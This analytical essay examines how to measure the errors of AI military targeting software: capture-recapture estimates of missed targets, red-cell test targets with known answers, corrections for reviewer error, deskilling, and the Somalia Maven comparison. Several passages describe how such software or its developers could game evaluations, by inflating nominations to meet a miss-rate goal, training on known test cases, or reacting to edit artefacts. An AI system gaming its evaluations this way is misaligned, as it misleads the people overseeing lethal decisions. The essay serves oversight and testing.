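5. Blind double review, with both lists mixed together, removes the nominations that are not valid targets.

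The coordinator has to seal both lists. Analysts who saw the machine's list first might sincerely believe they had noticed a building that they had actually passed over, and developers who saw the cell's list first could adjust the software and run it again.

Removing the software's influence on the cell is difficult. A program that labels vehicles in drone video may feed the software that recommends targets, in which case the cell would have to work without the labels too. The software may also have influenced where the drones flew, leaving the cell with little video of places the software did not prioritize. Letting the cell request some of its own imagery would reduce this problem, but other units would have to give up flying time.

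### Estimating what both lists missed

Suppose that, in the chosen areas, the machine nominated 400 targets and the cell nominated 60, with 45 on both lists. The machine missed 15 of the cell's 60 nominations, a miss rate of 25%.

If the cell's 60 are typical of all the valid targets, the machine found about 75% of the total. Since it found 400, the total must be about 400 / 0.75, or 533. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and usually write it as

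estimated total = (machine's list × cell's list) / on both lists = (400 × 60) / 45 ≈ 533

The two lists contain 415 different targets between them (400 + 60 − 45), which leaves about 118 that neither found:

| | Cell nominated | Cell did not nominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine nominated** | 45 | 355 |
| **Machine did not nominate** | 15 | about 118 (estimated) |

The cell in this example found only about 11% of the targets. The test still works because the 60 it found are a sample, which doesn't need to be complete, but the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 16% to 37%, which puts the total number of targets between about 475 and 640. To measure a miss rate of 25% to within five points, the cell would need to find nearly 290 targets. It would need more if targets cluster, since one barracks with 20 buildings gives less information than 20 separate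 sites. Sampling many small areas is therefore better than sampling one large one.

Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, set out five assumptions behind the estimate. Three of them concern the quality of the lists:

- **Every entry is valid.** If ten of the 15 nominations that only the cell made are mistakes, the machine missed five targets out of 50, or 10%. An error on both lists, such as a school that an old database still marks as a barracks, counts as a success for each.
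- **The matching is perfect.** If the coordinator overlooks five real matches, the overlap falls to 40 and the miss rate appears to be 33%.
- **The population is closed.** No targets may enter or leave between the two searches. A missile launcher that the machine saw on Monday may be gone by Tuesday, so both searches must use material from the same period.

The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy. At least one of the lists must give every target the same chance of appearing, and a target's appearance on one list must not change its chance of appearing on the other.

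### When both find the easy targets

People and software can both easily spot a large depot beside a main road, but both have trouble spotting a few crates under trees. Suppose the province really has 800 valid targets, 400 easy to spot and 400 hard. The machine finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 400 in all. The cell finds 49 easy targets and 11 hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 44 of the easy targets and one of the hard ones will be on both lists.

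The coordinator would see exactly the same numbers as before: 400, 60 and 45. But the estimates would be badly wrong:

| | Estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 533 | 800 |
| Machine's miss rate | 25% | 50% |
| Missed by both | 118 | 385 |

The error would not show in the counts. Hammond and colleagues call the independence assumption "impossible to verify" from such data. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) advises against producing any estimate when no suitable assumption can be found for the data set. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that lists in public health and demography often overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimates too low. This is probably why the same formula gave such a low figure for the German screening data.

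A force can at least show how much depends on the assumption. The odds ratio measures the link between the lists: the odds that the machine found a target that the cell also found, divided by the odds that it found one that the cell did not. If the lists are independent, the ratio is 1. For any other value,

missed by both = odds ratio × (machine only × cell only) / on both lists

An odds ratio of 2 would raise the 118 to about 237 and the miss rate to 39%. In simulations with the same odds ratio and 1,000 people to count, Hammond and colleagues got an average estimate of 958, which is 4% too low. Their error was small because their two lists held 80% and 70% of the people. With a cell that finds about a tenth of the targets, the estimated total would be 18% too low.

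In most cases it seems safest to treat the 25% as a probable minimum. A high measured miss rate is then good evidence that the software has a problem, while a low one is only mildly reassuring. The estimate could instead be too high if a commander told the cell to concentrate on the machine's known blind spots, because the cell would then find an unusual number of targets that the machine had missed. Such a search might be very useful, but the coordinator should not use it to calculate a miss rate.

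One way to reduce the bias is to make a separate estimate for each type of target. Splitting the 800 targets into easy and hard would give estimates of about 401 and 440, which are close to the truth. But the estimate for hard targets depends on a single match between the lists, and a second match would have halved it to 220.

The other is to add a third list, perhaps from a second cell with different sources or from another company's software. With three lists, statisticians can allow for any two overlapping more than chance would produce, as long as the link between those two is the same whether or not a target is on the third. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, used this approach to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from October 2023 to June 2024. Their estimate of 59,441 (confidence interval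 50,708 to 68,173) was about 26% above the official figure and about 10% below earlier estimates. Even with three lists, the answer depends noticeably on the method.

### Checking only what the machine flagged

A force could avoid a lot of trouble by estimating the miss rate from existing records instead of running the cell, but the estimate would nearly always be too low. In the earlier example, the software flagged 80 of a province's 160 valid targets, so its true miss rate is 50%. If officers investigate only flagged buildings, the records will show 80 valid targets and no misses. If patrols happen to come across 20 of the others, the records will show 20 misses out of 100, or 20%.

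This is verification bias, which arises when testers check for the right answer mainly in cases that the system flagged. In breast screening, interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, help correct it, but targeting has no good equivalent.

Sampling what the machine rejected, as lawyers do with documents, is a remedy that takes less work, because reviewers judge files they are given instead of searching a district for days. It also avoids the independence assumption, because a computer picks the files at random, although the result still depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Its weakness is that valid targets are too rare for a random sample to contain many, as in the earlier example of a province with 200,000 buildings.

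The software's scores could make the sampling more efficient. Suppose 60 of the 80 missed targets are among the 4,000 buildings that scored just below the cut-off for nomination. A random sample of 1,000 of those buildings would contain about 15 missed targets, enough for a rough estimate of how many the group contains. The other 20 are among the 196,000 buildings to which the software gave low scores, so a random sample of 1,000 from that group would very likely contain none.

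Sampling also requires a list to sample from. A party to a lawsuit can sample the documents its search rejected because it has them all on file, but software that looks for missile launchers in satellite images has no record of a launcher that it mistook for part of a hillside. A sensible force might sample the near misses often, because this takes few resources, and use the cell less often to look for targets that the software scored low or never detected.

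### What the Air Force compared

The closest public example is Experiment 3, the simulated battle at Nellis that Henley described in July 2025. Captain Abby Brown, the lead planner, said the organisers designed the scenario to focus less on the quantity of recommendations and more on their accuracy. Fletcher, whose news report draws on Henley's release, writes that observers compared the assessments of experienced staff with the AI's recommendations. Henley, however, refers only to courses of action for responding to a target, not to the nomination of targets.

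In a simulation, unlike a real province, the organisers know every target because they put them all there. They can count the targets missed by the software, by the people and by both, without assuming that the two find targets independently. Henley's account doesn't include these counts, though the squadron planned a full after-action report for Air Force leaders.

Another part of the experiment came closer to producing two lists. For the first time at the battle lab, two intelligence teams in different places, using different tools, fed their data into a shared pipeline to give everyone a common picture. If the organisers of a future exercise kept each team's findings separate until both had finished, they could compare the two-list estimate with the true number of targets. This would take little extra effort and would help show how strongly such lists overlap.

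### Whether the cell keeps skills alive

Besides testing the software, a cell might preserve the skill of finding targets without it. The best evidence on whether people lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after.

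The most obvious explanation for the decline is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but the patients may also have changed. A suspension of Poland's screening programme freed capacity for people on waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the rate before it arrived. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they did not measure.

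Two other studies did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and in 27.2% after it was gone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline.

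Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI throughout. However, they had three years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a response to critics of the Japanese study, accepts that the evidence on lost skill does not yet allow a firm conclusion.

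The Polish doctors were still doing 47% of their procedures without AI, which is the most worrying detail for a targeting cell. If their skills really declined, frequent unaided practice did not prevent it, and an analyst who joins the cell for one week in ten would get far less of it. To reduce this risk, a force could post analysts to the cell for months at a time, or give them a few weeks without the software before their lists counted.

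A decline in the cell's skill would also distort the test. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI can appear to improve detection partly because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. Similarly, a less skilled cell would probably find mostly easy targets. The machine would have found most of those too, so its measured miss rate would fall even if the machine had not improved.

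The analysts could also lose their independence if they studied the machine's list after each round, so it would be safer to train them on cases that reviewers had confirmed from other evidence.

According to the Department of War, some crews in the Air Force's speed trials worked without machine help so that developers could watch them and have a baseline for their tools. No force appears to have published a routine for preserving targeting skill by practising with the software off.

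### More nominations and more strikes

A critic of military AI could object that the cell may lead to more attacks, since its purpose is to find targets that the machine missed. Talbert warns that AI recommendations can lead to strikes that a commander might otherwise have skipped, and human nominations could have the same effect. This is most likely where a force has plenty of weapons but is short of approved targets.

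The coordinator could keep the cell's list out of the strike process, or have the cell work on material several weeks old, since many mobile targets will have moved by then. Neither safeguard is complete, because fixed sites will still be there and a commander could hardly ignore a launcher about to fire on friendly troops. An exception for urgent threats seems unavoidable, with the ordinary vetting and target validation still applied.

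The larger risk is that the force will set a goal for the miss rate and developers will meet it in the easiest way, by making the software nominate more. Suppose they relax the cut-off in the original example, and the software picks up 60 of the targets it had missed along with 140 buildings that are not valid targets. Its miss rate would fall from 25% to about 14%, but officers would have 140 more wrong nominations to catch. Anyone who sets a goal for the miss rate should therefore also set a limit on the false-nomination rate.

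Even people who want fewer strikes have a reason to care about what the software misses. Suppose it finds 90% of the ammunition stores in towns, where phones and cameras are common, and 40% of those in the countryside. Commanders working from its list would direct more of their strikes at towns, where more civilians live. Reviewers could approve every store on the list as a valid target without discovering the imbalance.

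## Test targets developed by a red cell

A cell that searches a province without the software can't tell how many targets both it and the software missed, because nobody knows how many targets the province contains. A red cell can avoid that problem by creating test targets itself and deciding the right answers in advance.

Armed forces already have red teams, but these do a different job from the red cell described here. In US documents, a red team usually challenges a plan or a proposed target before anyone acts on it. This may prevent a bad strike, but it can't measure the software's accuracy. If a red team objects to 10 of 100 nominations and the commander drops all 10, nobody learns how many of the 10 were valid targets. Test cases with known answers provide a standard against which the software's recommendations can be checked.

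### Challenging a target before a strike

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, prompted much of the recent US interest in challenging targets. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and US forces had intelligence suggesting another attack was coming. A strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours, believing it carried a bomb, then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of a classified report.

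The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law of war. The summary attributes the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Said used "confirmation bias" to mean interpreting information to support one assumption without considering alternatives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes some of what the team misread. Ahmadi took a laptop bag from his boss, which matched intelligence about the airport attack, and filled large containers with water, which the team took for explosives. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said as saying that the team never tracked the one it should have been looking for.

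The published recommendations include procedures against confirmation bias but don't specify them. Said was more specific with reporters. According to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), the review suggested using a red team in self-defence strikes carried out quickly. Someone in the strike cell would have the job of pointing out that the activity on the screen might be harmless.

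A challenger might well have asked whether the containers held water. But the team did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid organisation. CIA analysts working elsewhere reportedly saw signs of children but could not warn the operators in time. A challenger who looks at the same screen as the team lacks the same information. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that investigators had made similar recommendations many times before.

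### Red teams in the Pentagon's action plan

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) made red-teaming part of targeting policy. Its Objective 5, on target misidentification, required combatant commands to develop red-team procedures against cognitive biases throughout the targeting process, and the Army to set up a school. The plan called for two red-team posts at each of eight commands immediately. It projected that every combatant command, and each subordinate command responsible for joint fires, would eventually need four. None of the 11 actions under Objective 5 mentions test cases with known answers.

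Some of this happened. The Army, which had closed an earlier red-team school in 2021 for lack of money, began teaching the subject again in August 2023. *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) reports that Central, European and Africa Commands had hired red-team staff by November 2024. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how Central Command brought red-team analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, a series of strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. It does not give the number of targets they challenged.

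Few of the posts seem to have survived into 2026, though no public document gives a separate count. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reports that the Army stopped funding its red-team instructors, and the Joint Staff confirms that the Army gave up the training. The Department of War says some commands kept part of their civilian-harm staff, so a few red-team analysts may remain. The Joint Staff has begun exploring whether a centre at the University at Albany could provide the training instead.

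Even a well-staffed red team would lack a common standard on which to base its objections. The DoW Office of Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not set uniform levels of confidence for identifying a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required only uniform terminology. Without a shared threshold, one command might stop a strike over a doubt that another would accept.

### Building a case with a known answer

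Like the other two forms of reserve, this one is only a design. A red cell might begin with four kinds of case:

| Test case | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A real ammunition store owned by the force or an ally, presented as the enemy's | Valid target | The software misses genuine stores |
| A plywood missile launcher | Not a valid target | A rough likeness is enough to fool it |
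| A school in a former barracks, with the old database entry left in | Not a valid target | It trusts records over current images |
| A hospital marked with a red cross, with ambulances that resemble army lorries | Not a valid target | It ignores the emblem |

The cell and a coordinator would then take five steps:

1. The cell writes down what the site is and why the answer is right. A lawyer and an analyst from outside the cell check this, because a hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from it, and the case must leave no room for that argument. The coordinator locks the answer.
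2. The cell assembles the evidence: images from the force's own sensors, with invented intercepts and reports in the usual format.
3. The coordinator feeds this in where ordinary data arrive, so that the software has to process it. A case that entered as a finished nomination would test only the people.
4. Staff handle the case among their other work, without warning.
5. The coordinator withdraws it before it can reach a strike list, and compares the software's output and the staff's decision with the locked answer.

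Past mistakes are a good source of cases, because investigators have already established the truth. The cell could keep the misleading pattern from the Kabul case and change the details. For example, a man might leave an office, load a common type of van with heavy containers that in fact hold cooking oil, and drive towards a checkpoint. A red team that challenges live targets could also tell the cell which patterns most often worry it.

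### Scoring the software and the staff separately

Suppose the cell plants 40 sites that are not valid targets. The software nominates 12 of them, and the staff reject nine of those and approve three. The software's error rate is 30 percent, and the staff's is 25 percent. A tester who looked only at the final decisions would see three errors in 40 and might conclude that the software was fairly reliable, although the staff had caught three-quarters of its mistakes.

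The other 28 cases provide no information about the staff, who never saw them. To find out how people respond to a wrong recommendation, the coordinator could insert some cases as forged nominations with the software's usual label and score. These tests would measure automation bias in a working cell, which the laboratory experiments could not do. They would also deceive staff about what their software had produced, so the force should tell staff in general terms that such tests take place.

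The exercise Talbert took part in illustrates why the scores should be separate. The red team, which was playing the enemy, used tracking software that lost track of a disguised blue-team role-player leaving a hotel. An analyst succeeded where the software failed, but only with a cue from another sensor, so a scorer should record what prompted each correct answer. Exercises suit this kind of test because a role-player can say afterwards which door they used. Talbert presents the episode as an illustration, not proof, and a single case can't show how often such software fails.

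### Pass-or-fail tests for protected emblems

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security in 2026 after the Minab strike, proposes a narrower test. It calls on the Pentagon's chief of operational testing to introduce pass-or-fail tests of whether targeting software refrains from recommending a strike when a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is present. These emblems mark people and buildings that the Geneva Conventions protect. Commanders would also have to certify, before deployment, that a system took account of the aid organisations in their area.

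The article argues that aid workers can easily look like soldiers to software trained mainly on military targets. They travel in organised convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles. They also store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and stay in regular contact with armed groups. The article speculates that software may have flagged the car in Kabul, but concedes that outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. The Air Force Inspector General's summary mentions no algorithm.

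A pass-or-fail test suits emblems because the right answer is usually clear and a wrong one could lead to a war crime. But software can pass for the wrong reason. If it would never have nominated a particular building, its silence about the same building with a red cross on the roof shows nothing. The red cell should therefore build each case twice, with the emblem as the only difference:

| Without the emblem | With the emblem | Result |
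|---|---|---|
| Nominated | Not nominated | Pass: the emblem made the difference |
| Nominated | Nominated | Fail |
| Not nominated | Not nominated | No information about the emblem |
| Not nominated | Nominated | Fail: the emblem attracts nominations |

The cell should also vary the emblem's size, angle and condition, since a clean red cross seen from directly above is the easiest to recognise. The law also protects clinics with no emblem, and software that passed every variation might still nominate one as a target. Many aid organisations use their own logos, and each logo would need separate test cases.

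An enemy could exploit the rule by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Just Security acknowledges this risk but argues that the enemy's crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. The disadvantage to the force also seems tolerable, because the test would stop only the software from recommending the store. An analyst with good evidence of the deception could still nominate it.

### Finding failures without measuring rates

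Invented cases can't provide the software's false-nomination rate or miss rate, because the red cell picks them for their difficulty. Suppose the software is wrong about 30% of the cell's cases and 5% of everything else. If cases as hard as the cell's make up 1% of real work, the overall error rate is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.25%

If they make up 20%, it is 10%. The cell cannot tell which figure is closer, so a force that wants a rate still has to randomly sample real nominations, as in blind double review.

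The proportion of hard cases may also rise as an enemy learns what fools the software. Talbert cites open-source reports of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. The side that fell for them reportedly lost about half its strength. A set of test cases full of decoys may therefore represent current nominations poorly but better represent those in a war against a capable opponent.

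The red cell's results can also be used to compare versions of the software. If one version handles 36 of 40 cases correctly and the next handles 28, the update has probably damaged something, whether or not the cases are typical. The cell can run the set on a copy of the system in an afternoon, long before a random sample of new nominations would be ready. But it can find only the weaknesses its members think to test. People searching without the software have a better chance of finding a kind of target that nobody suspected the software was missing.

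### Learning the test

Airports have long mixed tests into screeners' ordinary work. Threat image projection is software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the screen then shows that the threat was artificial. Supervisors get a running record of how many of these threats each screener finds, which they could not get from real luggage because bombs are so rare.

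This is a good precedent for testing staff without warning, but a weaker one for testing software. The picture appears after the scanner has finished, so the score measures only the screener's performance. It also covers only the images in the library, and a screener who has seen the same pistol many times may recognise the picture. Frequent tests probably keep screeners more alert, which benefits passengers but makes the scores a doubtful guide to how screeners would perform without the tests.

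Targeting software could learn a red cell's cases even faster. If developers receive every case their system failed, they can train it on those cases, and its score will rise even if it is no better at other cases. The cell could give developers half the failed cases and keep the rest sealed, then test whether the system improves on both halves. It would also need to replace old cases regularly.

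Artificial evidence can also be recognizable as fake. A launcher pasted into a satellite image may leave slight traces at its edges, and software might respond to these instead of the launcher. To check, the coordinator could make equally slight edits to some ordinary images and see whether the software's output changes. People may be easier to fool, since analysts at the Houston crime laboratory rarely spotted the invented cases. But if a targeting cell did become suspicious, an analyst might dismiss a strange but genuine threat as another test. Staff should therefore have to treat every case as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise.

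### Preventing a strike on a test target

An airport screener who is fooled by a planted image causes at most a short delay, but a planted target that passes unnoticed through a live targeting system could get people killed. The red cell should never invent evidence against a real civilian building in a live system, because failing to withdraw even one such case could send a missile to a working hospital. It should run those cases in a sealed copy of the system or in an exercise, even though staff will then know they are being tested. For live work, the cell could use sites on ground the force controls, provided the location does not reveal the test.

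Live cases would also need at least two barriers. One could be an officer who holds the list of planted cases and checks every target against it before approval. The other could be a block in the weapon-planning software that rejects the planted coordinates. If a force plants 200 cases a year and a single barrier fails once in 1,000 times, a case will get past it about once every five years. Two barriers would let a case through about once in 5,000 years, but only if they fail independently. If both rely on the same list, a case missing from that list will get past both.

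The barriers would not prevent every kind of harm. A drone crew might spend hours watching an invented site and miss a real threat, or an allied force might receive the file and act on it. The coordinator should therefore limit how long each case stays live and which units can see it, and confirm afterwards that every copy has been deleted. A forgotten test file would leave a false record of a military site in the database, like the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

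## Whether human decisions are good enough to judge a machine

A red cell knows the right answer to each of its cases because it built them, but a force rarely learns the right answer for ordinary nominations. In breast screening, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows who was right, which is how researchers learned that the London panels had overruled 93 correct AI flags. A bombed warehouse may lie in territory that no investigator can reach. Even a large secondary explosion doesn't prove that the warehouse held ammunition, because fuel and flour dust can also explode. If the force doesn't strike the warehouse, it may never learn what was inside.

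Testers therefore have to rely on the conclusions of people who haven't seen the machine's recommendation, or on evidence that emerges after strikes, in place of a biopsy. The argument for a reserve assumes that the human conclusions are accurate enough to judge the machine (premise 4) and that strikes seldom provide the evidence (premise 3).

### When people do worse than the software

One objection to premise 4 is that analysts make mistakes too. They get tired, overlook things and disagree with one another, and good software may err less often than they do. A disagreement between an analyst and the software would then not prove the software wrong, since the analyst could easily be the one at fault.

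The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints (DASH), the trials that compared software with unaided crews, lend this objection some support. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the task in each of the three rounds held in 2025:

| Round | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object or unit | No figures | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people |
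| DASH 2 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about eight seconds, with accuracy on a par with people's |
| DASH 3 | Draw up whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

The evidence from the first round is thin. The figure of seven comes from an Air Force claim reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes an officer who said machine support improved the quality of decisions, but gives no numbers.

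In the second round, the software was fast but made mistakes. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the trials, said that some of the software's options would not have worked. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, gives the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones. The Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as the crews. If so, the crews must have made mistakes at a similar rate.

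The comparison was uneven in the third round, which looks worst for people. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives 97% for the best tool from seven teams and 48% for typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews beyond their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley does not report who scored the options, or whether the scorers knew which came from a machine.

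More importantly, nobody in these trials had to work out whether a building was an ammunition store. An expert can check a choice of weapon against known facts such as range, fuel and weather, but nominating a target depends on a fact the enemy is trying to hide. The trials make it plausible that software could outperform analysts at nominating targets, but they did not test this.

Later rounds have not supplied the missing evidence. DefenseScoop quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of a May 2026 trial was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' software but gives no accuracy figures for either.

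One result from the second round supports the reserve. According to the Department of War, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused more than two-thirds of that tool's errors. Even mediocre reviewers might expose a fault like that. Suppose they reject 40 nominations, 15 of which are bakery depots. Scattered human mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a cluster, so the force would have good reason to examine a few depots more closely. The reviewers might instead share a misconception about bakeries, but the closer look would reveal that too.

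### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

Testers can use human reviewers to measure how often the software is wrong, even if the reviewers are no more accurate than the software. To correct for the reviewers' own mistakes, testers need to know how often they wrongly approve a target and how often they wrongly reject one.

Suppose the reviewers accept 90% of valid targets and 20% of invalid ones. They judge 300 machine nominations and accept 249, or 83%. At face value, the software's false-nomination rate is 17%. But if *v* is the share of nominations that are valid, the reviewers will accept

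0.90 × *v* + 0.20 × (1 − *v*)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.83 and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90

So 90% of the nominations were valid and the false-nomination rate is 10%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The full breakdown is:

| | Valid target | Not a valid target | Total |
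|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers accept** | 243 | 6 | 249 |
| **Reviewers reject** | 27 | 24 | 51 |
| **Total** | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The reviewers misjudge 33 of these files and the software misjudges 30. Although the reviewers are slightly less accurate than the software they are testing, the correction still recovers the software's error rate.

The objection is stronger for individual cases, since 27 of the 51 rejections are mistakes. A rejection raises the chance that a target is invalid from 10% to 47%, which is ample reason to check the target again before a strike. But a developer who treated every rejection as correct would train the software to ignore 27 real targets.

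Without the correction, testers can greatly overestimate the false-nomination rate. In the earlier example of blind double review, the reviewers rejected 30 of 300 nominations, for an estimated false-nomination rate of 10%. If their settled answers had the error rates assumed here, the corrected rate would be zero, because reviewers who reject 10% of valid targets would reject 30 even if all 300 were valid.

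The correction makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 300 files would measure a 10% false-nomination rate to within about three percentage points if reviewers were perfect, but only to within about six points with these reviewers. The force would need about 960 files to reduce the margin to three points. If analysts were right only 77% of the time on both valid and invalid targets, as the West Point cadets were in their practice rounds, the margin for 300 files would be about nine points. If reviewers accepted valid and invalid targets equally often, their decisions would provide no information about the rate, and the correction could not be calculated because the formula would divide by zero.

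### Why the two rates are hard to know

The worked example assumes that the testers know the reviewers' two acceptance rates exactly. In practice they would have to estimate them, and small errors matter. If reviewers accept 83% of the machine's nominations, the false-nomination rate could be any of these:

| Reviewers accept | 20% of invalid targets | 40% of invalid targets |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of valid targets | 3% | 4% |
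| 90% of valid targets | 10% | 14% |
| 95% of valid targets | 16% | 22% |

To estimate the rates, testers need many cases whose true answers they know. If reviewers accept 54 of 60 sites known to be valid, the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate runs from about 80% to 95%. That range is too wide to be useful, and at its lower end the estimated share of the machine's nominations that were valid would exceed 100%. If reviewers accept 540 of 600, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. The false-nomination rate would then be between 6% and 13%, if the 20% figure were exact.

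Known cases are also unlikely to resemble ordinary ones. A red cell picks difficult cases, so reviewers will probably make more mistakes on them than on real nominations. Friendly troops can get reliable answers by inspecting sites they later capture, but those sites lie where the front line moved, and an enemy that had time to retreat may have emptied them.

The hardest rate to measure is the share of the machine's own mistakes that reviewers would accept. They might accept 20% of invalid buildings in general but 40% of those the software nominated, because an outdated database entry or a row of lorries at night can mislead people as well. A tester who used the 20% figure would report a false-nomination rate of 10% when the true rate was 14%.

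Comparing two reviewers who work separately gives a minimum for their average error rate, even when the correct answers are unknown. Whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 58 of 300 files, they have made at least 58 mistakes in 600 judgments, so their average error rate is at least about 9.7%. The true rate could be much higher, because the comparison doesn't reveal files that both reviewers got wrong.

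A force with only rough estimates of the two rates can still learn whether its software is getting worse. Suppose the reviewers' acceptance rate falls from 83% to 76% after an update. The original figures imply that the share of valid nominations has fallen by ten percentage points, and the other combinations in the table imply a fall of between 9 and 16 points. The force can conclude that the share has fallen, though not exactly how far, provided that the reviewers have not become stricter and the files are no harder to judge. Mixing some old files into the new pile would help testers check whether the reviewers have changed.

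No targeting force appears to have published either rate for its analysts, so nobody has demonstrated Premise 4. It is still plausible for measuring overall error rates and spotting repeated faults.

### Judging the software by its results in Somalia

If human decisions are a doubtful standard, a force could judge its software by what happens after strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempted something similar for early use of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that also produced Maven Smart System. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published the study on 18 November. It relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's computer vision reached a base in Somalia in December 2017.

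The method was to compare alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures, from which the last row below follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
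| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could easily be due to chance, because there were only about nine such strikes in the earlier period and just over 30 in the later one.

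The comparison can't isolate the effect of the software, because US policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. The looser rules covered only the last nine months of the earlier period but all of the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths even without Maven.

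Airwars also could not separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Airwars acknowledges that firm conclusions about AI's role are therefore almost impossible. The study's main finding is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who claim it did, but it is not evidence that the software made things worse.

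A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no response from the Pentagon, which could improve the comparison more than anyone else by releasing a list of the strikes that used the software.

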